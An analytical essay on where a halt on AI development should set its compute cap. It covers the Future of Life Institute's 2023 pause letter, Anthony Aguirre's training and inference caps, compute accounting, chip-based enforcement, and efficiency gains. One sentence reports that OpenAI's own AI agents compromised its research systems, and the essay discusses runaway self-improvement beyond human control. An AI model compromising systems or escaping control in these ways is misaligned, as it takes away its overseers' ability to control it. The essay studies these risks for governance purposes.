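# Where a halt on AI development should set its compute cap: the proposals of the Future of Life Institute and Anthony Aguirre

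## The 2023 letter: a pause at the level of GPT-4

A compute cap limits the amount of computation that a developer may use to build or run an AI system. People who want to halt or slow AI development often propose one because inspectors can measure computation, while there is no agreed way to measure intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has tried several times to specify where the cap should be. Its first and best-known attempt was the 2023 letter. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who helped found the institute in 2014, was its executive director at the time.

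The Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023 asked AI companies to train nothing more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. Aguirre's March 2025 essay, Keep the Future Human, proposed caps of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one. The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition without specifying a compute cap.

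### Counting computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, which "just means a computer multiplying or adding two numbers together" (Filan 2024, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*). FLOP measures a total, like the distance a car has covered, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a rate, like the car's speed. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers against huge amounts of data. Training ends, so a limit on training compute is a total in FLOP. Inference, which means running the finished model to produce outputs, can go on for years, so a limit on it is more naturally a rate in FLOP/s.

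Compute is a proxy for capability, and part of the case for capping it is that the two are correlated. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments, argued that the compute behind a general-purpose model largely tracks what the model can do and how much risk it carries. *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, prefers thresholds based on capabilities themselves but accepts training compute as a useful proxy until those thresholds mature.

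The rest of the case is practical. Compute is measurable, and only a few companies have much of it. Advisers stress both points in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). This practical argument has held up better than the correlation between compute and capability. GPT-5 took less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI models, although the comparison covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it. Experts who took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) were split over what role training compute should play.

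A cap forbids training runs above a set size, whereas a reporting threshold only triggers duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model passes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks, but may then carry on. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) separates the two ideas, with one column for registration duties and another for compute limits. It gives both Biden's order and the draft EU Act of the time a tick for registration and a cross for compute limits.

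The effect of a compute cap depends on where it sits relative to the frontier, meaning the largest training runs or the most capable models at a given date. A cap above the frontier allows some further scaling. A freeze sets the cap at the frontier, so that nobody trains anything bigger than the largest existing runs. A rollback sets it below the frontier, so that new models must use less compute than the largest existing ones did. Because the frontier moves, the same cap can have different effects at different dates. A cap at GPT-4's training compute would have been a freeze in March 2023, but it would be a steep rollback if a government adopted it in December 2026.

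### What the institute asked for

The central request of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is that "all AI labs" immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Although the letter was addressed to all labs, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, describes the target as "a very small pool of actors" with the means to train such models.

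The letter proposed a public, verifiable pause that included every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium". Some critics missed that the pause would be compulsory only if the labs failed to arrange a voluntary one.

The proposed pause looks much more open-ended than its six-month headline. The letter set six months as a minimum and gave no rule for when the pause would end. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In its April brief, the institute described the pause as lasting until the labs had such protocols in place. It also conceded in the FAQ that the wider governance work would take longer than six months.

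The institute wanted to halt only what it called the "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". Companies could keep selling and using the systems they had already released, and research could continue if it focused on making existing systems more accurate, safe and interpretable, among other qualities. The institute also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, establish liability rules and track large pools of computing power.

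### A line with no number

The letter calls for a pause on models "more powerful than GPT-4" but does not define power. Kahn (2023) pointed this out within a week in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The institute replied in its FAQ that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could "for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold". It did not propose a threshold, and in the same FAQ it restated the demand as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4".

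The letter's "more powerful" and the FAQ's "larger" set different limits. Suppose a lab uses a better training method to build a model half the size of GPT-4 that beats GPT-4 on every test. The letter's wording forbids that model and the FAQ's wording permits it. The reverse is true of a model that is much larger than GPT-4 but performs worse. A lab knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, but finds out how capable the model is only afterwards, so "larger" works as a rule for deciding which runs may begin and "more powerful" mostly doesn't. The letter's wording is also in tension with its own list of permitted work, because a more accurate GPT-4 is, on most tests, a more powerful GPT-4.

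All of this was plausible in 2023. In April of that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at MIT that the era of giant models was ending and that "we'll make them better in other ways" (Meyer 2023, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told an interviewer that the trend towards smaller and more efficient models was "even more scary" and that they were "not that much less powerful" (Albergotti 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). Yet in the same interview he described the letter as a call to pause "ever more gigantic models", and such a pause would not have covered smaller ones.

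The letter's limit can only be estimated in FLOP, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits this figure, along with the model's size and hardware, citing competition and safety. A rival that wanted to comply in March 2023 therefore had no official figure to check its plans against.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the run. Lee (2025) says in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that training lasted 90 to 100 days, which implies an average speed of about 2.6×10^18 FLOP/s. Epoch labels its estimate "low-precision". It gives the same label to its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranges from 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP, a ninefold spread. So 2×10^25 FLOP is a sensible round number for the letter's limit, and a regulator would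 have had to set it by decree.

The institute used an early version of Epoch's estimate in its April brief, with a chart that put GPT-4 at about eight times the compute of the next-largest model. On these figures, a cap at GPT-4's level would have stopped OpenAI from scaling up, while every other lab could still have scaled up about eightfold before reaching it. The institute answered worries about rivals catching up by saying that six months is too short for that, which is plausible for a six-month pause but much less so for the open-ended version.

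The letter also quotes OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which the company wrote that leading developers might "at some point" need to agree to limit how fast the compute behind new models grows. The institute added, "We agree. That point is now." But it was asking for more than OpenAI had suggested. The pause, read as a compute cap, allowed no growth beyond GPT-4, whereas a limit on the rate of growth would still let each run be bigger than the last. For example, if the leading labs had agreed to no more than a doubling each year, a run of 4×10^25 FLOP would have been allowed by March 2024.

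### Whether anyone could have checked

The letter calls for a verifiable pause but, as Kahn also noted, gives no method of verification. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and saw no realistic way to carry it out without government enforcement. His view of enforcement was closer to the institute's than his criticism suggests, since the letter also has a clause about governments stepping in. He objected mainly because he thought such a step would be anti-competitive and bad policy.

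The institute replied more fully in the April brief, arguing that compute is easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms because the most advanced models need thousands of specialised chips running for months, and few companies make those chips. It therefore recommended that governments monitor how data centres use their compute, require large suppliers and cloud providers to know their customers, and regulate the chip supply chain so that firmware, the software built into a chip, can alert regulators to an unauthorised large run. Tegmark added in September that the largest chip clusters draw megawatts of power and that "you can detect it from space".

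This is a decent answer for a pause starting in 2025 or so, but it does little for one that was meant to start immediately, because the reporting firmware and the monitoring regime were only proposals. Satellite images of a data centre also give at best a rough idea of its capacity, in FLOP/s, while the limit applies to the total compute used in a single training run. Lee calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. In satellite images, 23 permitted runs would look the same as one forbidden run 23 times the size. Telling them apart requires access to the chips or the company's records, so the firmware proposal matters more than the satellites.

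### What followed

The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when Kahn reported on it, 27,565 by 5 May 2023, and 31,810 when the Future of Life Institute's page was last archived, in August 2026. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's most senior researchers, signed it, as did Elon Musk and a few employees of Google's DeepMind lab. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, criticized it for asking for too little.

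The labs responded coolly to the letter. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had made no comment when Kahn's story appeared, and a spokesman for Anthropic called the debate helpful without committing the company to anything. Altman told the MIT audience that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. That criticism was fair, because the letter gave no number for the cap. He also said that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4, and in May he told the US Senate that it had no plans to start on GPT-5 within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

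OpenAI, the only company the limit really constrained, nominally came close to observing it for most of 2023, but only because of its product schedule. It had agreed to nothing, and no outsider was checking. Google was developing its Gemini models over the same months. According to Meyer, Musk, who had just signed the letter, had reportedly set up an AI company and bought thousands of chips to train his own model.

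No lab announced a pause in response to the letter. On its first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that "if anything they have sped up." Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make it respectable to discuss one. By that measure the letter did well, with Senate hearings and a great deal of press. Training does sometimes stop for safety reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after its own AI agents compromised its research systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The suspension had no link to the letter, and the compute went to other work in the meantime.

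Models trained with more compute than GPT-4 appeared soon after the six months ended. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.0×10^25 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-4's. In February 2025 Musk's company released Grok-3, which took an estimated 4.6×10^26 FLOP, about 22 times as much as GPT-4. It was the first model in Epoch's data to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch expected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

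By September 2023, the Future of Life Institute had changed its own request, and Aguirre was talking about "slowing down" AI. In *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), Axios interpreted this as a quiet retreat from the six-month pause. That month, the institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) asked governments for reporting requirements on large training runs, followed by licences.

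The institute gave numbers in its scorecard at the end of October. A national authority would have to approve the developer's safety plan before a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would need approval from a new international agency. Formally, these thresholds only triggered approval, and the institute gave its own policy a cross under compute limits. The 10^27 threshold came close to a cap, however, because before releasing such a model the developer would also have had to formally prove that it was controllable and aligned with human values, and in 2023 nobody could prove that of a large language model. Aguirre used the same 10^27 FLOP in his 2025 essay and called it a cap.

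## Aguirre's caps: what they count and how the numbers were chosen

Keep the Future Human grew out of an essay that Aguirre first posted in November 2023, eight months after the pause letter, and revised twice in 2024. Its cap on training, 10^27 FLOP, is 100 times higher than the one he was using in February 2024, and its cap on running a model is 10,000 times higher.

The caps are Aguirre's own proposal. In earlier versions of the essay, he said it gave his opinions and was not an official position of the Future of Life Institute. He repeated the disclaimer in 2025 in *Keep the Future Human*, but added that his views and the institute's were "compatible". In practice the two are close. The institute holds the copyright to the essay's website and promoted the essay on its podcast. He was still its executive director at the time, according to the notes to the episode, *Keep the Future Human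 (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025).

### From GPT-4's level to 10^27 FLOP

In the first version, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) argued for stopping roughly where AI then was. Aguirre put GPT-4's training at about 10^25 FLOP and wrote that this number "may signify the threshold between human-competitive and super-human capability". He wanted an indefinite hard limit on training compute and a second limit on how fast a model runs.

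Aguirre based the speed limit on the pace of human thought, which he estimated at about seven tokens a second, a token being a word or part of a word. GPT-4 needed about 560 trillion operations to produce one token, so matching that pace would take a few times 10^15 FLOP/s. He therefore gave 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s as the speed at which such a model keeps pace with a person. He wanted the most powerful and general components to stay near human speed because people cannot meaningfully supervise a system that works far faster than they do.

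In February 2024 Aguirre still argued for stopping at the then-current level, but he wrote the caps as letters, N and M, and used 10^25 FLOP and 10^16 FLOP/s only as illustrations in footnotes. In September 2024 he gave numbers in a worked example, with 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP/s for running. In March 2025 he raised these to 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s. The training figure rose tenfold each time, while the running figure was unchanged in September and then rose 10,000-fold in about six months.

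Aguirre explains in a footnote that 10^27 is more compute than any AI system had been trained with by then, and that a better understanding of how capability scales with compute might justify a larger or smaller number. He doesn't explain why he chose 10^27 rather than 10^28. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 had already used nearly half that amount by February 2025, so a developer in March could use only about twice as much compute as Grok-3 before reaching the cap.

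Aguirre gives no reason for setting the speed cap at 10^20 FLOP/s. The best clue is another footnote, about o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. He estimates that o3 spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each question in ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that a competent person solves in 10 to 100 seconds. To match that person's speed, o3 would have to run at about 10^20 FLOP/s. If the cap came from this estimate, it updates the old human-speed limit for models that think for longer. Aguirre may instead have wanted round numbers, since each cap is exactly 100 times the level at which his reporting duties begin.

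Neither explanation shows that 10^20 FLOP/s is safe. The cap would limit o3 to roughly human speed, but it would also allow about 30,000 copies of GPT-4 to work together at human speed, if each needed as much compute to run as GPT-4 originally did.

### Why the cap could be high

In the first version, from 2023, Aguirre intended the caps to prevent "superhuman general-purpose AI", meaning AI at least as good as human experts at nearly everything. In the last version, from 2025, he calls this "full AGI" and relies on the caps mainly to prevent AI that goes beyond it.

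In *Chapter 8* of the essay, Aguirre separates the developments that governments must prohibit from those they must manage. The main one to prohibit is a runaway to superintelligence, in which AI systems design better AI systems until nobody can control the result. A prohibition needs a clear line, and he draws it with the compute caps, as a "hard backstop". Powerful general systems short of superintelligence already exist and vary widely, so he leaves them to liability law and licensing.

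Aguirre calls a compute limit a somewhat blunt tool and concedes that it is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI "unless it is quite low". He does not consider a cap of 10^27 FLOP low, so he expects that AGI capable of disrupting a whole society could be built under that cap.

The scheme therefore depends on superintelligence needing more compute than the caps allow, and Aguirre never shows that it does. His own account of AGI makes this harder to believe, because he argues that AGI could design improved versions of itself, including the software and the neural networks, and that nothing about the human level would stop the process. An AGI that a company had legally trained with 9×10^26 FLOP could look for ways to get more out of the same compute. The cap on running speed would slow that search, which is perhaps the best argument for having one. But the caps mostly work as a backstop only if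 the rules that apply below them keep companies from building AGI.

### Liability and licences

Aguirre proposes liability as a tool that could be used quickly, because AI developers are already liable for damage and legislators could clarify the law without waiting for detailed technical standards. A system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence would count as "abnormally dangerous", a legal category that also covers explosives. Liability would be strict, so an injured party would not have to prove fault, and joint and several, so every company involved in making or hosting the system would be liable for the harm. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre hopes companies would then choose not to build full AGI until they could show it was controllable.

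A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability through a safe harbour, either by showing that the system is weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be safe, or by keeping its compute below a threshold. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre sets that threshold at least ten times below the caps, and a developer would only have to supply credible estimates to qualify this way.

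The compute safe harbour is a weak point because a model below the threshold qualifies even if it is autonomous, general and as good as an expert. By Aguirre's figures, the training compute of every leading model in mid-2024 was within a factor of a few of GPT-4's, so most or all of them would have qualified. If someone finds a way to train AGI with less than 10^26 FLOP, the strictest liability rules would not apply to that system.

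Licensing would close part of this gap. Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale harm, and he wants a regulator to take over, with tiers based on how many of the three properties a system has in strong form. He counts GPT-4 as strong in generality only, and o3 as strong in intelligence. A system with none of the properties faces no special requirements, and a system with one may need an approved safety case before release. With two, the developer must register the training run and pass independent audits before release. With all three, a national authority must approve the developer's safety and security plan before training starts, and release requires a guarantee of bounded risk and a kill switch that nobody can remove.

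The top tier covers any model that exceeds either cap. No safety case unlocks it, and the prohibition lasts until governments agree internationally to lift the cap. Compute thus matters at three levels:

| Level | Training | Running | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and reporting | above 10^25 FLOP | above 10^18 FLOP/s | The developer reports its compute to a regulator |
| Safe harbour | below 10^26 FLOP at most | below 10^19 FLOP/s at most | Ordinary fault-based liability |
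| Cap | above 10^27 FLOP | above 10^20 FLOP/s | Prohibition |

Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard in AI data centres at the time, so 10^20 FLOP/s is about 100,000 of them. At its rated speed, such a cluster would reach 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Real training runs are well below the rated speed, and at a third of it, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take nearly a year. The speed cap applies to a model's outputs, not its training, so a lab with a million H100s running at their rated speed could legally reach 10^27 FLOP in under two weeks.

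### What goes into the total

A training cap is easy to dodge if only the last training run counts. A lab could train one model just under the cap, have it write the training data for a second model, and repeat. Aguirre's accounting rule is meant to prevent this. For any output of a model, he defines a compute causal graph, which contains every digital computation whose result could have changed that output. The graph includes the computation used to produce the output, train the model, prepare its data, and train any other model that supplied some of the data. The count goes back through earlier models and stops only where a human "has provided a significant change to the input". In doubtful cases, the computation counts.

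The capped quantities all come from this graph. Training compute is the total for a neural network. Output compute is the total for a single output, including the training of every network involved. The inference compute rate is the compute used for the next output divided by the time since the last one. A model that uses 10^19 FLOP over ten seconds to produce its next answer is running at 10^18 FLOP/s.

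Aguirre applies the 10^27 FLOP cap to output compute in the chapter but to training compute in the appendices. The difference is trivial for a single answer, because o3 used only about a hundred-thousandth of the cap even on its most expensive puzzle. It matters for an AI agent that works for months, since each output depends on the earlier ones and the total keeps growing. An agent running at the speed cap would use 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. It would have to stop before then under the chapter's wording, but could continue under the appendices' wording.

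Aguirre's approximation for running speed can also give too high a figure. For a model that produces outputs at a steady rate, he equates the inference compute rate with the speed of the whole cluster. This is fine for one system that fills a cluster, but in a data centre that serves a million unrelated users, one user's answer does not depend on another's. Each conversation therefore has its own rate under the definition, far below the cap, but the approximation might make the data centre illegal.

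The rule matters most in distillation, where a developer trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher). Suppose the teacher took 4×10^26 FLOP to train and another 10^25 FLOP to write the training texts, and the student then took 2×10^25 FLOP to train, about as much as GPT-4. The customary count includes only the student's own training, which puts it well within the safe harbour. Aguirre's count adds all three figures, for a total of 4.3×10^26 FLOP, so the student loses the safe harbour but stays under the cap.

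If the teacher instead took 9.8×10^26 FLOP to train, the same student would come to 1.01×10^27 FLOP and be illegal, although its teacher is legal and far more powerful. A lab that trained a model right up to the cap could not distil or fine-tune it, because both add to the total. To leave room for either, labs would have to keep the first training run a little below 10^27 FLOP.

The rule is much harder to apply to models trained largely on AI-written data. Text on the web now comes from many different models, and the rule, read literally, counts the entire training compute of each one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok-3 together took about 5.3×10^26 FLOP to train. Even a student with a single graphics card would therefore start more than halfway to the cap if they trained a model on a web crawl with text from all three.

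Only the rule that counting stops at a significant human change prevents this absurd result, and Aguirre does not define such a change. Presumably rewriting half of a chatbot's essay would qualify and posting it unedited would not, but nobody can sort billions of web pages this way. A workable standard would probably count only the models that a developer deliberately uses to produce training data, and ignore other model output on the web. That seems sensible, although it would encourage developers to avoid the count by publishing a model's output before training on it.

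Failed experiments raise a similar problem. If researchers train several models and discard most of them "on the basis of human judgment", the discarded ones do not count. This implies that they do count when software chooses which model to keep. Fifty discarded trial runs would then add nothing to the total if a researcher compared the results, but all fifty would count if an AI agent did.

The unit of compute also needs a convention, because the measured performance of AI hardware can vary by a factor of ten with the precision of the arithmetic and the chip's design. That is as large as the gap between the safe harbour and the cap. Aguirre proposes 16-bit operations as the standard, with conversion factors for other operations, and wants a standards body to write the detailed rules. He notes that the Frontier Model Forum's existing guidelines are less precise than his and exclude more compute.

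### Enforcement through chips

Aguirre's example of how governments could introduce the caps starts with a US pause. The executive branch would cite national security and ask companies not to begin any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would go to every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there. Aguirre acknowledged in the September 2024 version that there might be no clear way to enforce this step, but expected most companies to comply anyway. That seems optimistic after the labs' response to the 2023 letter, although a request from the White House carries more weight than one from a non-profit. The US government would also press other countries to follow and warn them that it might lift the pause if they refused.

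Licensing would follow within about a year. Companies would register every training run above 10^25 FLOP, and chipmakers would add controls to their AI hardware, partly through updates to existing chips. Any cluster with fast internal connections and a capacity of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The governor would by default be the company that sold the chips. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key that ties it to approved software. Each licence would cover a fixed amount of computation, after which the chips would need a new one, so the governor could switch a model off by not renewing. The governor would also report the total computation to the regulator, who could compare it with the register to look for undeclared runs.

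Chips could carry other controls. A built-in list of permitted connections would limit how many chips can work together. A governor could check a chip's location by timing its replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away.

The permission threshold leaves a wide margin against cheating. A cluster just below 10^18 FLOP/s would need about 32 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. To get there sooner, a cheating developer would have to combine many small clusters, but Aguirre points out that training a large model currently requires very fast links between the chips. If developers learn to train well over slow links, much of this margin will disappear.

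Chip-level metering alone also can't measure everything the accounting rule counts. A meter can record how many operations a cluster performed, but not whether another model wrote the training data. In the distillation example, it would record the student's 2×10^25 FLOP but miss the 4×10^26 FLOP inherited from the teacher. To count those, a regulator would need the developer's records or what Aguirre calls attested training, a cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute behind a model. He says secure hardware could provide this proof, but a first version of the system would probably have to rely on developers' own estimates.

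The last two steps are international. The United States, China and any other country that hosts advanced chip manufacturing would negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would impose the chip rules at home and restrict exports of high-end hardware to countries that stayed out. Eventually the chips would report directly to the agency, and the limits it agreed with its members would be legally binding. The agency could lower the caps to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if developers could give something like a proof of safety.

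Aguirre thinks checking compliance would involve only a handful of companies, because the supply chain is narrow. ASML alone makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips. He still expects objections about privacy and surveillance, and he admits that within a country the system would look much like nationalising computation. He prefers that to a merger between governments and the leading AI companies. He would also endorse A Narrow Path, a more centralised plan built on outright prohibitions, but expects it to need even more political will.

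Until such an agency exists, it is up to Aguirre to adjust the numbers, and he has not changed them. According to the website, *Chapter 8* (Aguirre 2025) was last edited on 11 March 2025.

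## What happens to a fixed cap as models, chips and algorithms improve

No developer is publicly known to have trained a model with more than 10^27 FLOP in the 21 months since Aguirre proposed that figure as a cap. In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. xAI released it in July 2025 after training it with about 5×10^26 FLOP, half the cap.

### Where the frontier stands

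Epoch finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. If that trend had held after Grok 4, the largest runs would have reached the cap, which is about twice Grok 4's training compute, in log 2 / log 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months. The cap would then have become a freeze in December 2025. By December 2026 the largest runs would be close to 5×10^27 FLOP, and the same cap would be a rollback to about a fifth of the frontier.

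This doesn't seem to have happened, at least at Anthropic. In early December 2026 its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, which is under a tenth of the cap, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure.

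A shortage of chips can't be the reason. The largest data centre that Epoch knows of, Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips, or 7×10^20 FLOP/s by Aguirre's conversion. At a third of its rated speed, the site could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about seven weeks and one of 10^26 FLOP in five days. Anthropic evidently considers other uses of the chips more valuable. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

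McCandlish's figure is for single training runs, whereas Aguirre also counts the compute behind any model that wrote the training data. Even so, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would reach the cap of 10^27 only if this additional compute came to at least 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

Much less is public about the other labs. Epoch AI often infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, and in tests on models with known compute this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so it has no figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly every leading model since those three has been a reasoning model. No public compute figures seem to exist for GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so one of them could have passed 10^27 FLOP without outsiders knowing.

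On the known figures, the cap is still above the frontier and has constrained nobody. The more pressing worry is that developers can now build the most capable models with far less compute than the cap allows. Kaplan thinks a lab might stay at the frontier in future without a single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit its own pace of research. Aguirre's safe harbour from strict liability could extend up to the same figure.

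### The falling price of a capability

Algorithmic efficiency is the reason a fixed cap loosens. With better software, as Epoch AI explains, developers can reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g every year. A cap that is meant to hold capability constant then has to fall at the same rate:

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

Here C(0) is the original cap and t is the number of years since it was set. Epoch estimates that g is about 3 for language models. Aguirre proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP in March 2025. By December 2026, 1.75 years later, it should have come down by a factor of 3^1.75, or about 6.8, to about 1.5×10^26 FLOP. If it stays at 10^27, it permits a model that would have taken about 6.8×10^27 FLOP when he proposed it. Aguirre concedes that such a cap may not stay useful for long.

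The result depends heavily on g:

| Yearly gain (g) | Equivalent cap in December 2026 | Equivalent cap in March 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0×10^26 FLOP | 3.1×10^25 FLOP |
| 3 | 1.5×10^26 FLOP | 4.1×10^24 FLOP |
| 5 | 6.0×10^25 FLOP | 3.2×10^23 FLOP |
| 10 | 1.8×10^25 FLOP | 1.0×10^22 FLOP |

Anthropic's disclosure allows a rough check. Some of its models advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute, and to do that they must have been more capable than Grok 4. A fivefold reduction in compute over at most 17 months implies a g of at least 3.1. I wouldn't treat that figure as precise, because the comparison is between two companies' models and Grok 4's training may have been unusually inefficient.

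The gain may also be speeding up. AP (2026), citing an independent monitoring group, reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the pace of algorithmic progress also doubled, each year would bring what had been two years of gains, and a g of 3 would become 9.

### Whether an agency could keep lowering the cap

Aguirre would leave such adjustments to his international agency, which would have to act often. With a g of 3, a cap becomes 50% too loose in a little over four months, and with a g of 9, in about two months. No treaty body renegotiates binding limits that quickly. Members could instead write the formula into the treaty, so that the cap falls by a set factor each year unless they vote otherwise. They would still have to agree on g.

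Most of the evidence on g is inside the labs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. An agency with legal powers could demand the same evidence, but it would have trouble explaining a new cap publicly without revealing that information. Access would not settle the value of g either, because METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

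A falling cap is also harder to enforce. A cluster just small enough not to need Aguirre's chip permissions would take 32 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, less than five years to reach 1.5×10^26 FLOP, and 48 days to reach the 4.1×10^24 FLOP that the formula gives for March 2030. The agency would therefore have to keep extending the permission system to smaller clusters, and eventually to universities and ordinary companies.

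Lowering the cap does little to slow efficiency gains. The cap limits the compute used in each training run, but a lab can still run as many small experiments as its chips allow. An agency that wanted to slow those gains would have to limit each lab's total research compute, which Aguirre's caps don't do.

### The cap on running a model

Aguirre's other cap, 10^20 FLOP/s for running a model, is already only about a seventh of the capacity of New Carlisle, one of the largest sites. Epoch puts the site at 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion, so a seventh of it comes to roughly 160 megawatts and $5 billion.

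Whether the cap binds depends on what it applies to. If it applies to a cluster, Anthropic could not use the whole of New Carlisle to serve a model, even to unrelated customers. If it applies to a model, every copy of a popular chatbot counts towards one total, wherever it runs, but a company could avoid the cap by selling several slightly different models. Aguirre's definition is closest to a cap per system, because it adds up the computation that one output depends on. Under it, seven systems could each run at the cap in New Carlisle, as long as they did not use each other's work.

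That condition would be very hard to enforce. Hardware controls can restrict the fast links that training needs, but AI agents can cooperate by sending each other text, which needs only an ordinary internet connection. A regulator would have to read the developer's logs to find out whether seven systems were working as one. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, mentions a limit on how many copies of itself a system may run, which would address the problem more directly, but he adds that there is no way to enforce such limits yet.

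Efficiency gains weaken this cap too, and probably faster. Epoch finds that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If the computation needed fell at even the ninefold rate, then after 1.75 years about 2×10^18 FLOP/s, or some 2,000 H100s, could do what had required 10^20 FLOP/s. This overstates the fall in computation, because cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower prices.

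### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

Training compute was a better proxy for capability when nearly all of it went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Labs now follow pretraining with extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains why a FLOP spent on one is not equivalent to a FLOP spent on the other. The model gets something to learn from at every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives a single bit of information, such as whether its answer was right.

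Reinforcement learning has had large effects, though it looks weak by that measure. Kaplan compares three OpenAI models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, and by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, at 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but their capability scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, starting roughly when reasoning models appeared.

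Aguirre's training cap counts reinforcement learning compute the same as pretraining compute, but nobody knows the right ratio between them. The training cap also misses most of what a model gains by reasoning for longer at run time. The speed cap doesn't cover those gains either, because a model can spend ten times as much compute on a problem by taking ten times as long.

### Capping perplexity instead

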